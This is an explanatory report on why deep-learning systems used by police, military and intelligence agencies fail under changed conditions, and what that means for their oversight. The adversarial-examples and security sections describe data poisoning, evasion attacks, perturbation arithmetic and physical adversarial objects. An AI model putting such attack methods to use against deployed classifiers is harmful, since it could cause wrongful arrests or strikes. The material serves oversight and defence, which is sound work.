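# How Deep-Learning Systems Fail in Use, and What That Means for Overseeing Police, Military and Intelligence AI

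## What these systems do in the security sector and what counts as failure

Deep learning is a form of machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. "Deep" refers to the many layers of simple arithmetic applied to each input. The method made computers much better at recognising what is in a picture. Error rates on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from 26 percent to less than 3 percent, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Police forces, border agencies, armed forces and intelligence services now use deep learning to search for faces, find vehicles in aerial images and sort through intelligence. Their officers make arrests and order strikes based partly on its output.

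### From examples to a score

Suppose an air force wants software that finds trucks in drone video. People first go through thousands of frames and draw a box around every truck. The mix of places, seasons, cameras and trucks in those frames is the training distribution. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a frame as a grid of pixel values and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each candidate object. The adjustable numbers start out random, so the scores are useless at first. A training program compares each output with the human label, adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what a truck looks like, so anything that separates trucks from the rest of those frames can end up in the formula, including the colour of the road.

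Before training, the engineers set aside some of the labelled frames. They then run the trained model on these held-out frames and count its mistakes. This is a fair measure of performance on frames from the same collection, but a weaker guide to performance on frames from another country or camera. Engineers call this change in the input "distribution shift". The National Academies give the example of a racing drone that learned a course by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, the human champions won easily.

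When developers put a model into use, they usually freeze its adjustable numbers and copy it to wherever people need it. The frames it then receives have no labels, so the software does not detect when an answer is wrong.

The output is still only a score, say 0.83 for "truck", and someone has to turn it into a decision. They usually do this by setting a threshold, a score above which the screen shows an alert. A lower threshold catches more trucks but also produces more false alarms. The right setting depends on how bad it would be to miss a truck compared with bombing a tractor, which is a judgement for commanders and lawyers as much as for engineers.

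In face search, the model converts each face into a list of numbers, and the software measures how close two lists are. The resulting score measures how similar the faces are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person, which also depends on who is in the database and how rare true matches are. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, selects one and repeats. The reader sees only the finished text and has to decide how far to trust it without a score.

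### The main uses

British police run face searches against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, says the software takes an image from CCTV, a phone or social media and lists the most similar records. An operator then checks them before passing matches to the investigating officers. Forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

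Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it. In a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police monitored the cameras remotely while officers on the street made the stops, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

ShotSpotter, a commercial gunshot detection system that many American cities have bought, uses microphones on roofs and poles. Its software classifies loud bangs as gunfire or other noises, estimates the location by comparing when the sound reached each microphone, and sends the recording to a human reviewer before police get an alert. Weapon detection systems use image models to find visible guns in footage from ordinary security cameras.

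The best-known system for detecting objects in drone and satellite imagery is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. Its models identify objects and attach confidence scores to potential targets, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Maven also does target recommendation. Once someone has confirmed a target, the software suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a human gives the final go-ahead. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports defence officials' claim that they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes, but the figure doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Israel's Lavender system picks out people instead of objects, and NDTV, citing the Guardian, reports that it produced 37,000 potential targets.

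Language models are the newest of these systems. NDTV places Anthropic's Claude at the centre of Maven, and officials cited by Terrill say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operational work. Neither source gives an error rate. The National Academies note that in medicine such models have confidently given false answers, for example by putting non-existent information into a summary. An intelligence analyst who reads the summary because there is no time to read the pages would struggle to catch such an error.

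### What counts as failure

A failure is a gap between what the user relied on and what the system did. The definition includes reliance because software can work exactly as designed and still mislead. A face search, for example, ranks pictures by likeness. If the culprit's picture is not in the database, every candidate is somebody else, and a detective who treats the top one as an identification has relied on something the search never provided. A wrong alert that an operator checks and dismisses is an error but not yet a failure. A missed weapon can also be a failure, because a guard who leaves the watching to a detector relies on it most when it shows nothing.

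Failures can start in the data, the model, the user or the institution around them. An inspection of British face searches found all four. Officers had uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, which made the results less reliable, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of facial recognition arrest risks*, which relays the Guardian's account. That is a data failure at the point of use. Data can also fail much earlier, when the training examples leave out some kinds of people or places. The same account describes an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag members of ethnic minorities, which is a model failure even if the training examples caused it.

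Some users misunderstood what a match is. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not know they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. Corroboration is useful only if it is independent, meaning that the face match neither produced nor shaped it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when other evidence should raise doubt, may explain some of these failures, but some of the investigators may simply never have been trained. The_misunderstanding was more serious in Florida, where police treated search results as grounds for arrest (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*).

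Institutions fail when nobody has the job or the means to notice these problems. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that seven British forces had not appointed an auditor for their face searches. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) records that officials reported trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals, and that agencies did not regularly share what they had learned from buying AI.

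One bad arrest can involve all four, so an official finding of "human error" or "algorithmic error" may be true but explain little.

Some faults around these systems have nothing to do with learning. Servers go down, networks drop messages, and databases hold records that they should not. HMICFRS found that custody photographs police should have deleted were still available to face searches. A match against such a photograph may be accurate, but the record-keeping is at fault. Outdated intelligence would also be a fault of this kind. Investigators raised questions about it after a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A rough test is whether the output would still be wrong if the same input went through working hardware with correct records. If so, the error is in the learned model, and restarting a server or cleaning up a database will not fix it.

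Ordinary faults may well be more common than machine-learning faults. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood sorted the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with spreading the work over many computers. But outages are failures that somebody noticed, and a model that keeps returning plausible wrong answers doesn't cause one, so the count probably understates model errors by an unknown amount.

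### How these failures differ from a breakdown

A model given a bad input usually returns an output in the normal form and at the normal speed, sometimes with a high score. Its user may therefore not notice the failure, whereas a person holding a radio that stops working or a rifle that jams knows at once.

A deep-learning system's errors also tend to cluster. The National Academies report that models trained on one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from other machines. A hospital that owned only the original make would never find out. Similarly, a security detector might work in the desert where its makers tried it but miss vehicles under trees. An average over all conditions can completely hide such a cluster of errors. The tested conditions therefore matter, meaning the places, sensors, populations and weather in which someone has measured performance.

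Engineers can give some assurance about older automated equipment by testing it exhaustively or analysing it mathematically to show that it stays within bounds. In *AI Accidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) explain that this does not carry over to deep-learning systems because there are too many possible inputs to try. They argue that checking a sample of decisions can show acceptable behaviour on average but gives no confidence about extreme cases.

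A worn part fails in one vehicle, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it. This is also true of conventional software, but there an engineer can often find the faulty line and correct it, while a learned error is spread over millions of numbers. Arnold and Toner list the use of one model in many settings among the conditions that make severe accidents more likely. Maven has moved a long way in that direction. More than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. Separate systems are a nuisance to run, but they give analysts a chance to notice when two of them give different results.

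### Who oversees the security sector

The security sector consists of the police, border, military and intelligence bodies that may use force, detain people or conduct surveillance, and those who manage and oversee them. An oversight body is an institution outside the operating unit that can examine its conduct. Examples include parliamentary committees, inspectorates such as HMICFRS, auditors such as the GAO, data-protection authorities and courts. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, a 2025 guide from DCAF, the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, adds ombudsman offices and independent commissions, and gives journalists and campaign groups a separate monitoring role. One such group, Airwars, which records civilian casualties, reviewed the early use of military AI in Somalia, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it had reduced harm.

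These oversight bodies get less help from the public in finding failures than the overseers of civilian systems do. Model quality is hard to monitor from the inside, so the public is often the first to detect an incident, as Underwood (2021) told fellow engineers. Customers of a shopping site can complain about odd recommendations, but nobody outside an intelligence service sees its alerts. Even regulators can be uninformed. In December 2025 the ICO, Britain's data-protection authority, disclosed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned only the week before of bias in the algorithm behind the Police National Database, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, had findings on that algorithm in 2024, according to Biometric Update.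 Favourable results can be just as hard to check. The Metropolitan Police announced a single false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, but had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch asked about it.

Problems can be discovered despite secrecy. Essex Police paused its own live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), but that discovery depended on the force choosing to look.

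Errors are even harder to correct when the organization using the system has coercive power. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but a suspect in custody may not know that police ran a face search before the arrest, and the police hold the records that would show it. After a military strike, the people best able to dispute the identification may be dead, and the evidence that the target was wrong may be under rubble in territory that investigators cannot enter.

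Security systems also have opponents who want them to fail. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes two ways of attacking a model. In poisoning, the attacker slips false examples into the training data. In evasion, the attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misclassifies it, for instance by shaping hostile network traffic to resemble harmless traffic. A successful evasion leaves no alert to investigate. Agencies have a fair reason to keep test results from the public, since a list of weak spots would help an attacker, but that reason applies much less to an inspector with a security clearance.

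### How the concern entered policy writing

Arnold and Toner's 2021 brief for policymakers described AI failures as accidents. They called machine learning "profoundly fragile" and distinguished three kinds of failure: robustness failures, in which unexpected inputs cause a malfunction; specification failures, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer meant; and assurance failures, in which people cannot adequately monitor or control the system. In one of their invented scenarios, a missile-defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches. In another, insurgents paint patterns on school buses so that a targeting model classifies them as enemy vehicles. These scenarios are not evidence of how often such accidents happen, but Arnold and Toner also cited real wrongful arrests after false face matches. They asked the US government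 for shared reporting of accidents and near misses, funding for safety research, capacity to set standards and run tests, and international cooperation.

A year later, Scott-Hayward made the narrower demand that buyers refuse any AI-based security system that came without evidence of testing against deliberate attack. Her paper treats brittleness, which she defines as the inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions, as a security weakness. By 2025, governance institutions had taken up the subject. GC REAIM, a commission initiated by the Dutch foreign ministry, published *Responsible by Design* (2025), a guidance report on military AI, and DCAF's guide set out duties for armed forces, ministries, suppliers and overseers. The DCAF guide covers far more of the security sector than the CSET brief does, but much less of how the systems work. DCAF asks armed forces to audit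 the performance of their AI systems but does not specify what the auditors should measure.

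## Theory of why learned models fail when conditions change

Auditors measuring a system's performance will probably start with its score on held-out examples. Most machine-learning theory assumes that the inputs in use will resemble those examples. A smaller body of work covers inputs that don't, and its guarantees are weak unless someone collects labelled examples from the new conditions.

### What a test score estimates

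Write x for an input, such as a video frame, y for its correct label and h for the model, so that h(x) is the label the model gives. Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x with label y where the developers collected their data, and q(x, y) the same probability where the agency uses the model. L is 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error in each setting is a weighted sum over all possible inputs and labels:

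R_p(h) = Σ p(x, y) · L(h(x), y)

R_q(h) = Σ q(x, y) · L(h(x), y)

The test score estimates R_p. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard form of guarantee: with high probability, the measured error lies within a small margin of R_p. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but more test frames don't bring the estimate any closer to R_q, because they also come from p. An agency could test on ten million desert frames and learn almost nothing about the model's error in forests.

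### Three kinds of shift

The probability p(x, y) of an input x with a label y equals p(x) · p(y|x), the chance of the input times the chance of the label given that input. It also equals p(y) · p(x|y), the chance of the label times the chance of the input given that label. The formulas below, which follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), change one factor at a time.

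In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but the rule connecting inputs to labels, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons to classify. A security example is a truck detector trained on desert footage and then used over pine forest.

In label shift, the frequency of each class changes from p(y) to q(y), while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. Suppose half the clips in a gun detector's test set show a gun, and a school then installs the detector in a corridor where almost no clips do. Even if guns look the same as before and the model recognises them equally well, a much larger share of its alerts will be wrong.

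In concept shift, p(x) · p(y|x) becomes p(x) · q(y|x), so the correct label for the same input changes. Suppose an armed group drives a particular type of white pickup, and analysts label these pickups hostile. The group then abandons them and an aid agency buys them. The footage looks the same, but the old labels are now dangerous. In the extreme case, every yes becomes a no, so a model that was perfect under p is wrong about every input under q. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type for any learned model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule linking inputs to labels. The model needs further training, possibly with new labelled examples.

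A real deployment can involve all of these shifts at once, and it is hard to know which ones an agency is facing. Engineers often assume covariate shift because it is the easiest to handle, but *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) points out that this assumption cannot be verified statistically. Checking that the rule has stayed the same would require labels from the new setting, which the agency usually lacks.

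### A hypothetical detector in snow

A shift in proportions is enough to ruin a good score. Suppose a vehicle detector is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 40 percent of the time in snow. These figures are invented for illustration. If 2 percent of the test frames contain snow, the detector scores

0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40 = 93.9 percent.

In a winter when 60 percent of the frames contain snow, it scores

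0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 40 = 62 percent.

The model is exactly as good in snow as it was on the day of the test, but snow counted for very little in the test result. Researchers call this sub-population shift.

The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to improve. Suppose one supplier improves the detector slightly in clear weather and another doubles its accuracy in snow.

| Hypothetical detector | Clear weather | Snow | Test score | Winter score |
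|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 93.9% | 62.0% |
| Better in clear weather | 97% | 40% | 95.9% | 62.8% |
| Better in snow | 95% | 80% | 94.7% | 86.0% |

An agency that chooses a detector by its overall test score picks the one that is better in clear weather, even though the other would work much better in winter. Separate scores for each kind of weather would prevent this mistake, but only if somebody recorded the weather and thought it might matter.

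### A bound on error in a new place

Can the agency put a ceiling on R_q before it goes to the new place? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Take a class H of possible models, for example all the networks of a given design. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

R_q(h) ≤ R_p(h) + ½d + C + λ

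The term R_p(h) is the error in the old conditions. To get d, take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest gap for any pair, doubled, is d. In practice an agency estimates it from m unlabelled inputs from each setting, and C allows for the error in that estimate:

C = 4 · √[(2D · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

D is the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in H does well in both places, and training on old data cannot produce a good one for the new place.

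The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. The error of h in the new place is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which the two models disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on old inputs by at most ½d. On old inputs, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors on those inputs. Adding these up gives the bound, with C covering the error in estimating d.

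An agency usually cannot compute this ceiling. It would need labels from the new place to calculate λ, and if it had enough of those it could count the mistakes directly. Calculating the gap d requires a search through every pair of networks in the class. No computer can finish that search, and stopping early may give a value too low to guarantee a ceiling. C is also very large because neural networks are so flexible. If D is one million, which is low for a network with millions of adjustable numbers, and m is 100,000 images, then C is about 62. That puts the ceiling at 6,200 percent or more, although an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Bringing C below 1 would take nearly 700 million images.

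Later bounds have mostly had similar trouble. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 and found that none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. They then computed four themselves, for digit recognition and X-ray classification. All four bounds exceeded 100 percent error until the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the calculation. Some then became informative, but the researchers had chosen tasks that met two strong assumptions, covariate shift and overlap between old and new inputs.

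*ODD* (2025) gives a method based on how far classifiers disagree in the new place, which needs no labels from there. Its general bound still contains a joint-error term like λ, which disappears when one labelling rule is correct in both places. The method can therefore replace the labels with the assumption that such a rule exists.

A high ceiling does not mean that a model will fail, either. A network can easily tell desert photographs from forest photographs, so ½d is likely to be close to its maximum of 1 even if the truck detector works well in both. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) criticises bounds like Ben-David's as overly pessimistic because they describe the worst case. The paper instead averages over the situations that might plausibly arise. Its method measures how much all the labelling rules that fit the old data disagree about inputs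 from the new place. If they disagree a lot, every learning algorithm must have a high average error. This is a fairer way to measure difficulty, but it requires a probability for each situation that might arise, and a border agency has no obvious way to get those probabilities.

Ben-David and colleagues are more optimistic when a small labelled sample from the new place is available. They train the model to minimise a weighted average of its errors on the old and new data, and d and λ matter less as the new data gets more weight. On product reviews, some weightings did better than training on either dataset alone.

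Agencies cannot, in general, make up for a lack of labels by collecting more unlabelled footage, even though it is much cheaper. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for software that returns a short list of possible labels, such as "van or minibus". The list must include the right label at least, say, 90 percent of the time for every type of vehicle. The proof constructs two worlds with identical footage. In the first, minibuses appear only in images that are easy for the model, while in the second they also appear in some of the hard images. Software with no labels from the new place returns the same lists in both worlds, so it either misses too many minibuses in the second or returns needlessly long lists in the first.

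A labelled audit resolves this. For ten vehicle types, with 90 percent coverage and 95 percent confidence, Han and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 57 labelled examples of each type before the audit can set a usable cut-off. Rare vehicles make the audit take longer, since 57 of them have to appear. This minimum is a worst-case result, and Han and colleagues note that old labels can be enough in some cases, such as pure label shift.

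### Why reweighting cannot replace missing situations

If the agency knows that 60 percent of the winter's frames will show snow, it can correct the test score from the snow example before the winter starts. It counts each snow frame 0.60/0.02 = 30 times and each clear frame 0.40/0.98 = 0.41 times, which gives 62 percent. In general, engineers multiply the error on each old example by q(x)/p(x). Under covariate shift, the average weighted error on the old data equals R_q exactly, given unlimited data.

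The heavy weights are a problem when data is limited. A test set of 10,000 frames would contain only 200 with snow, and each would count 30 times. By a standard rule of thumb, the reweighted score would be only about as reliable as a score from 550 frames of actual winter footage.

If the test set contains no snow, the weight is 0.60/0, which is undefined, and no weight can turn clear frames into snow frames. Reweighting therefore needs overlap: every input that can occur in the new setting must have had some chance of occurring in the old one. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the old distribution itself, not just the sample drawn from it, leaves the probability of a label undefined for inputs outside its range. Any value for that probability is equally consistent with the old distribution, so an average over the new inputs can come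 out as almost anything. They conclude that existing definitions of concept shift break down when old and new inputs don't overlap.

One method for bounding a model's error under new conditions pairs each new situation with nearby old ones. It measures how far apart the paired inputs are and how much their labels differ. The new error is at most the old error plus these two measurements, each multiplied by a constant for how sharply the model or the error measure reacts to a change. Engineers can estimate both only with labelled data from the old and new conditions. An agency with such data could measure its error directly, so the method is more useful for finding out why a model is failing than for avoiding the need to collect new data. It also works best when the model's output changes slowly as the input changes, and adversarial examples show that this is often not true of ordinary networks.

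### Models with equal scores

Dong and colleagues' observation that many rules can fit the old data has a practical counterpart called underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrated this by training dozens of copies of an image classifier with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The copies had almost identical scores on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on pixelated images. The researchers saw the same pattern in models for detecting eye disease, where copies agreed on images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type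 of camera missing from the training data.

In these experiments, the model's behavior outside its tested conditions depended partly on random numbers used in training, and the test score did not reveal this. The same could happen when a supplier retrains a detector every few months. If an agency approves each version because its score matches the previous one's, it may be accepting a model that behaves differently in rain, for example.

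Shortcut learning is a related problem, in which training reliably finds a rule that works on the available data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were in the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images laid out the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to the other corners, it called stars moons and moons stars, because it had learned position and ignored shape. Classifying by position and classifying by shape both have zero error under p, so no test on data from p could have shown which rule the network was using.

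A truck detector that relies on the colour of the road has learned a shortcut too. Comparing many trained copies of the detector would help an auditor find underspecification, but it could miss a shortcut because every copy may have learned it. The security researcher Battista Biggio told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that even networks of different designs often pick up the same correlations from the data. To find a shortcut, someone has to guess what it might be and collect images in which relying on it gives the wrong answer.

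### Adversarial examples

Researchers call the altered inputs in evasion attacks adversarial examples. The changes are often too slight for a person to notice. A simplified model shows how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each of a million pixel values by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If every pixel changes by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, and always in the direction that raises z, then z rises by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.004 = 4. That can move z from −2 to 2 and the score from 0.12 to 0.88.

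Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move z by about 0.004, a thousand times less. A test with ordinary camera noise can therefore miss the weakness. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they behave enough like one, for small changes to the input, to have the same weakness.

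Physical objects can produce the same effect. Communications of the ACM reports that in 2018 undergraduates at MIT printed a toy turtle that Google's image software consistently labelled a rifle from different angles. The National Academies describe an experiment from the same year in which researchers put stickers on stop signs and a model classified the signs as speed limit signs.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples exploit defects in the model or real patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that they exploit real patterns. They made tiny alterations to pictures so that a network misclassified them, for example mistaking a dog for a cat, and then relabelled each picture with the wrong class. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures did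 far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore have carried information that helps to tell cats from dogs, though people cannot see it and a small change can reverse it.

Nakkiran (2019), replying in the journal *Distill*, built adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and taught a new network nothing useful, so they look like plain defects. This result is compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who needed to show only that some adversarial examples use real patterns. The dispute still matters for the choice of remedy. Better training might remove defects with little effect on the ordinary test score, but removing fragile patterns that help would lower it, and a supplier competing on that score has a reason to keep those patterns.

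Recent work has not solved the practical problem. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, reviewed defences for image and language models and found that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks often perform worse against new ones. This is also a distribution shift, but here an opponent chooses q after seeing the defence.

### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

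Models often fail to give low scores to inputs unlike anything in their training, partly because of how they calculate scores. A typical classifier divides a total of 1 among the labels it knows. If those labels are truck, bus and tank, it has to divide the total among them even when shown a combine harvester, and it may give tank a high score because the harvester is large and has a long tube sticking out. Training taught the network which features separate tanks from buses, but didn't require it to recognize when an object is neither.

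Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved a stronger result for a common type of network. The function such a network computes is made of flat pieces joined together, and the outermost pieces extend forever. As an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction, z grows steadily and the score approaches 1. At z = 2 the score is 0.88, and at z = 10 it is 0.99995. The theorem shows that distance from the training data does not automatically lower confidence. However, it is about inputs that are extremely far away, and pixel values have a maximum, so it does not prove that a network will be confident about any particular strange photograph.

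A system that can label an object "unknown" can still fail. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night. According to the National Academies, the car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, which delayed the braking.

Engineers can also add a separate detector that warns of unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no such detector is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs might turn up. A detector has to let most familiar inputs through, so there is a large region in which it gives no warning, and new kinds of input can fall entirely inside that region. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*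 (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved other impossibility results, including for cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. It also identified conditions under which detection is possible, so a detector can be worth having if its makers say which changes it should catch and test it on those.

No detector of this kind can catch pure concept shift, because p(x) stays the same and the inputs look as familiar as before. The white pickups, for example, look the same as they did when fighters drove them.

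Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the common practice of using a classifier's uncertainty or internal features to judge whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier may be uncertain about a blurred truck even though it was trained on trucks, while one trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aircraft a cat. The researchers found that larger models and more data did not remove this mismatch.

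### What broad pretraining changes

Many current systems start from a model that a company has trained on a huge collection of images or text. An agency or its supplier then adapts the model with a smaller collection of its own. A natural objection to the theory is that such a model's training data covers nearly everything, so few inputs will be unfamiliar.

This does help. A broader p covers more of q, so situations with no examples become rarer. One model is also more likely to do well in both the old and the new conditions, which makes λ smaller. For example, there is good reason to expect a truck detector trained only on desert footage to have trouble in snow, but less reason if the detector was built from a model already trained on millions of winter photographs.

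The mathematics still applies, though, because Chen and Xia note that their results hold whether x is a raw image or the output of an earlier model, which many pretrained systems use as input. Broad coverage also does not ensure that situations appear in the right proportions. Snow could make up 2 percent of an internet collection, as it did in the hypothetical test set, and the average score would again hide a weakness in snow. The adapted model can also still be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues tested copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, and found that copies with similar test scores relied on gender stereotypes to different extents.

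An agency also cannot tell whether the overlap condition holds for its own cameras if the company does not disclose its training data. Thermal video and radar images are much scarcer on the internet than holiday photographs, so security work is one of the areas where the reply is least convincing. When many agencies adapt the same pretrained model, their versions may all inherit the same shortcuts.

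Pretraining helps least with concept shift. Training data may include every make of pickup in the world, but it can't show whether the armed group sold its trucks after the data was collected.

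## What a score means and how much testing can prove

A face-search score measures the similarity between two photographs, not the probability that they show the same person. If a search returns a man's custody photograph with a score of 85 percent, an investigator could easily misread this as an 85 percent chance that he is the person on the CCTV footage, or even that he committed the crime. The National Academies explain that software compares faces by score because no two photographs of a face are identical. Developers often rescale the score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability, but the scale has no fixed meaning. The National Physical Laboratory notes in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind Britain's Police National Database, that scores depend on the algorithm and that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.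 The test subjects included a pair of identical twins, and scores between one twin's pictures and the other's fell within the range typical of two pictures of the same person.

The probability that the man is the person on the footage also depends on how many other people could have produced the same score. Even a correct match would not prove guilt, since he may be on the footage because he bought a newspaper ten minutes before the robbery.

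### From error rates to wrong alerts

The same problem affects live cameras. Let π be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. Let t be the detection rate, meaning the share of those people who trigger an alert, and f the false-positive rate, the share of everyone else who triggers one. If N people walk past, the cameras produce about N · π · t correct alerts and N · (1 − π) · f false ones. Dividing the false alerts by all alerts gives the share of alerts that are wrong:

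w = (1 − π) · f / [(1 − π) · f + π · t]

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Whatever the crowd's size, the result depends on the share of wanted people in it.

Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, gave the example of 100,000 people passing through a transport hub. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the cameras would raise 100 false alarms, according to IT Brief Australia. If 10 people in the crowd are on the watchlist and the cameras detect 9 of them, 100 of the 109 alerts, or 92 percent, are wrong. If 1,000 are on the watchlist and the cameras detect 900, only about 10 percent of alerts are wrong.

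At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts from South Wales Police's face-recognition system were false, or 93 percent. The force blamed the newness of the technology and poor images from Interpol and UEFA, according to Engadget's *Police face recognition misidentified 2,300 as potential criminals* (2018).

### The Western Australian trial

More recent results are much better. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the totals from the force's trial of live face recognition from June to October 2026. The force reported an error rate of 0.00065 percent, which is 9 incorrect alerts divided by 1,380,882 faces scanned. That is about 150 times lower than the rate in the transport hub example. The same 9 errors make up 3.1 percent of the 292 alerts. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*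 reported figures after three months that show a similar gap between the error rate per face scanned and the error rate per alert.

| Western Australian trial | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Errors as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Errors as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
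| Share of alerts wrong with a tenth as many correct alerts (hypothetical) | 28% | 24% |

In the last row, the number of errors stays the same but the number of correct alerts falls to a tenth, as might happen if police used the same cameras to look for a much rarer group. The software would be no worse, but officers who acted on every alert would approach the wrong person about one time in four.

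A milder version of this may have happened at the Perth Royal Show. The cameras there produced 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, less than a third of the rate elsewhere in the trial. If the show had the same rate of false alerts per face as the trial overall, about 1.5 of its 15 alerts, or 10 percent, would be expected to be false.

Both ways of counting errors are legitimate. The rate per scan measures a passer-by's risk of a false alert, and the rate per alert measures how far an officer should trust an alert. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* sensibly recommends that police publish both. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants a different measure, based on how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. If half do not, he argues, the error rate will be 50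 percent. But a court may acquit a man whom the cameras recognised correctly, so his figure would measure the quality of the arrests, which matters, but not the accuracy of the matches.

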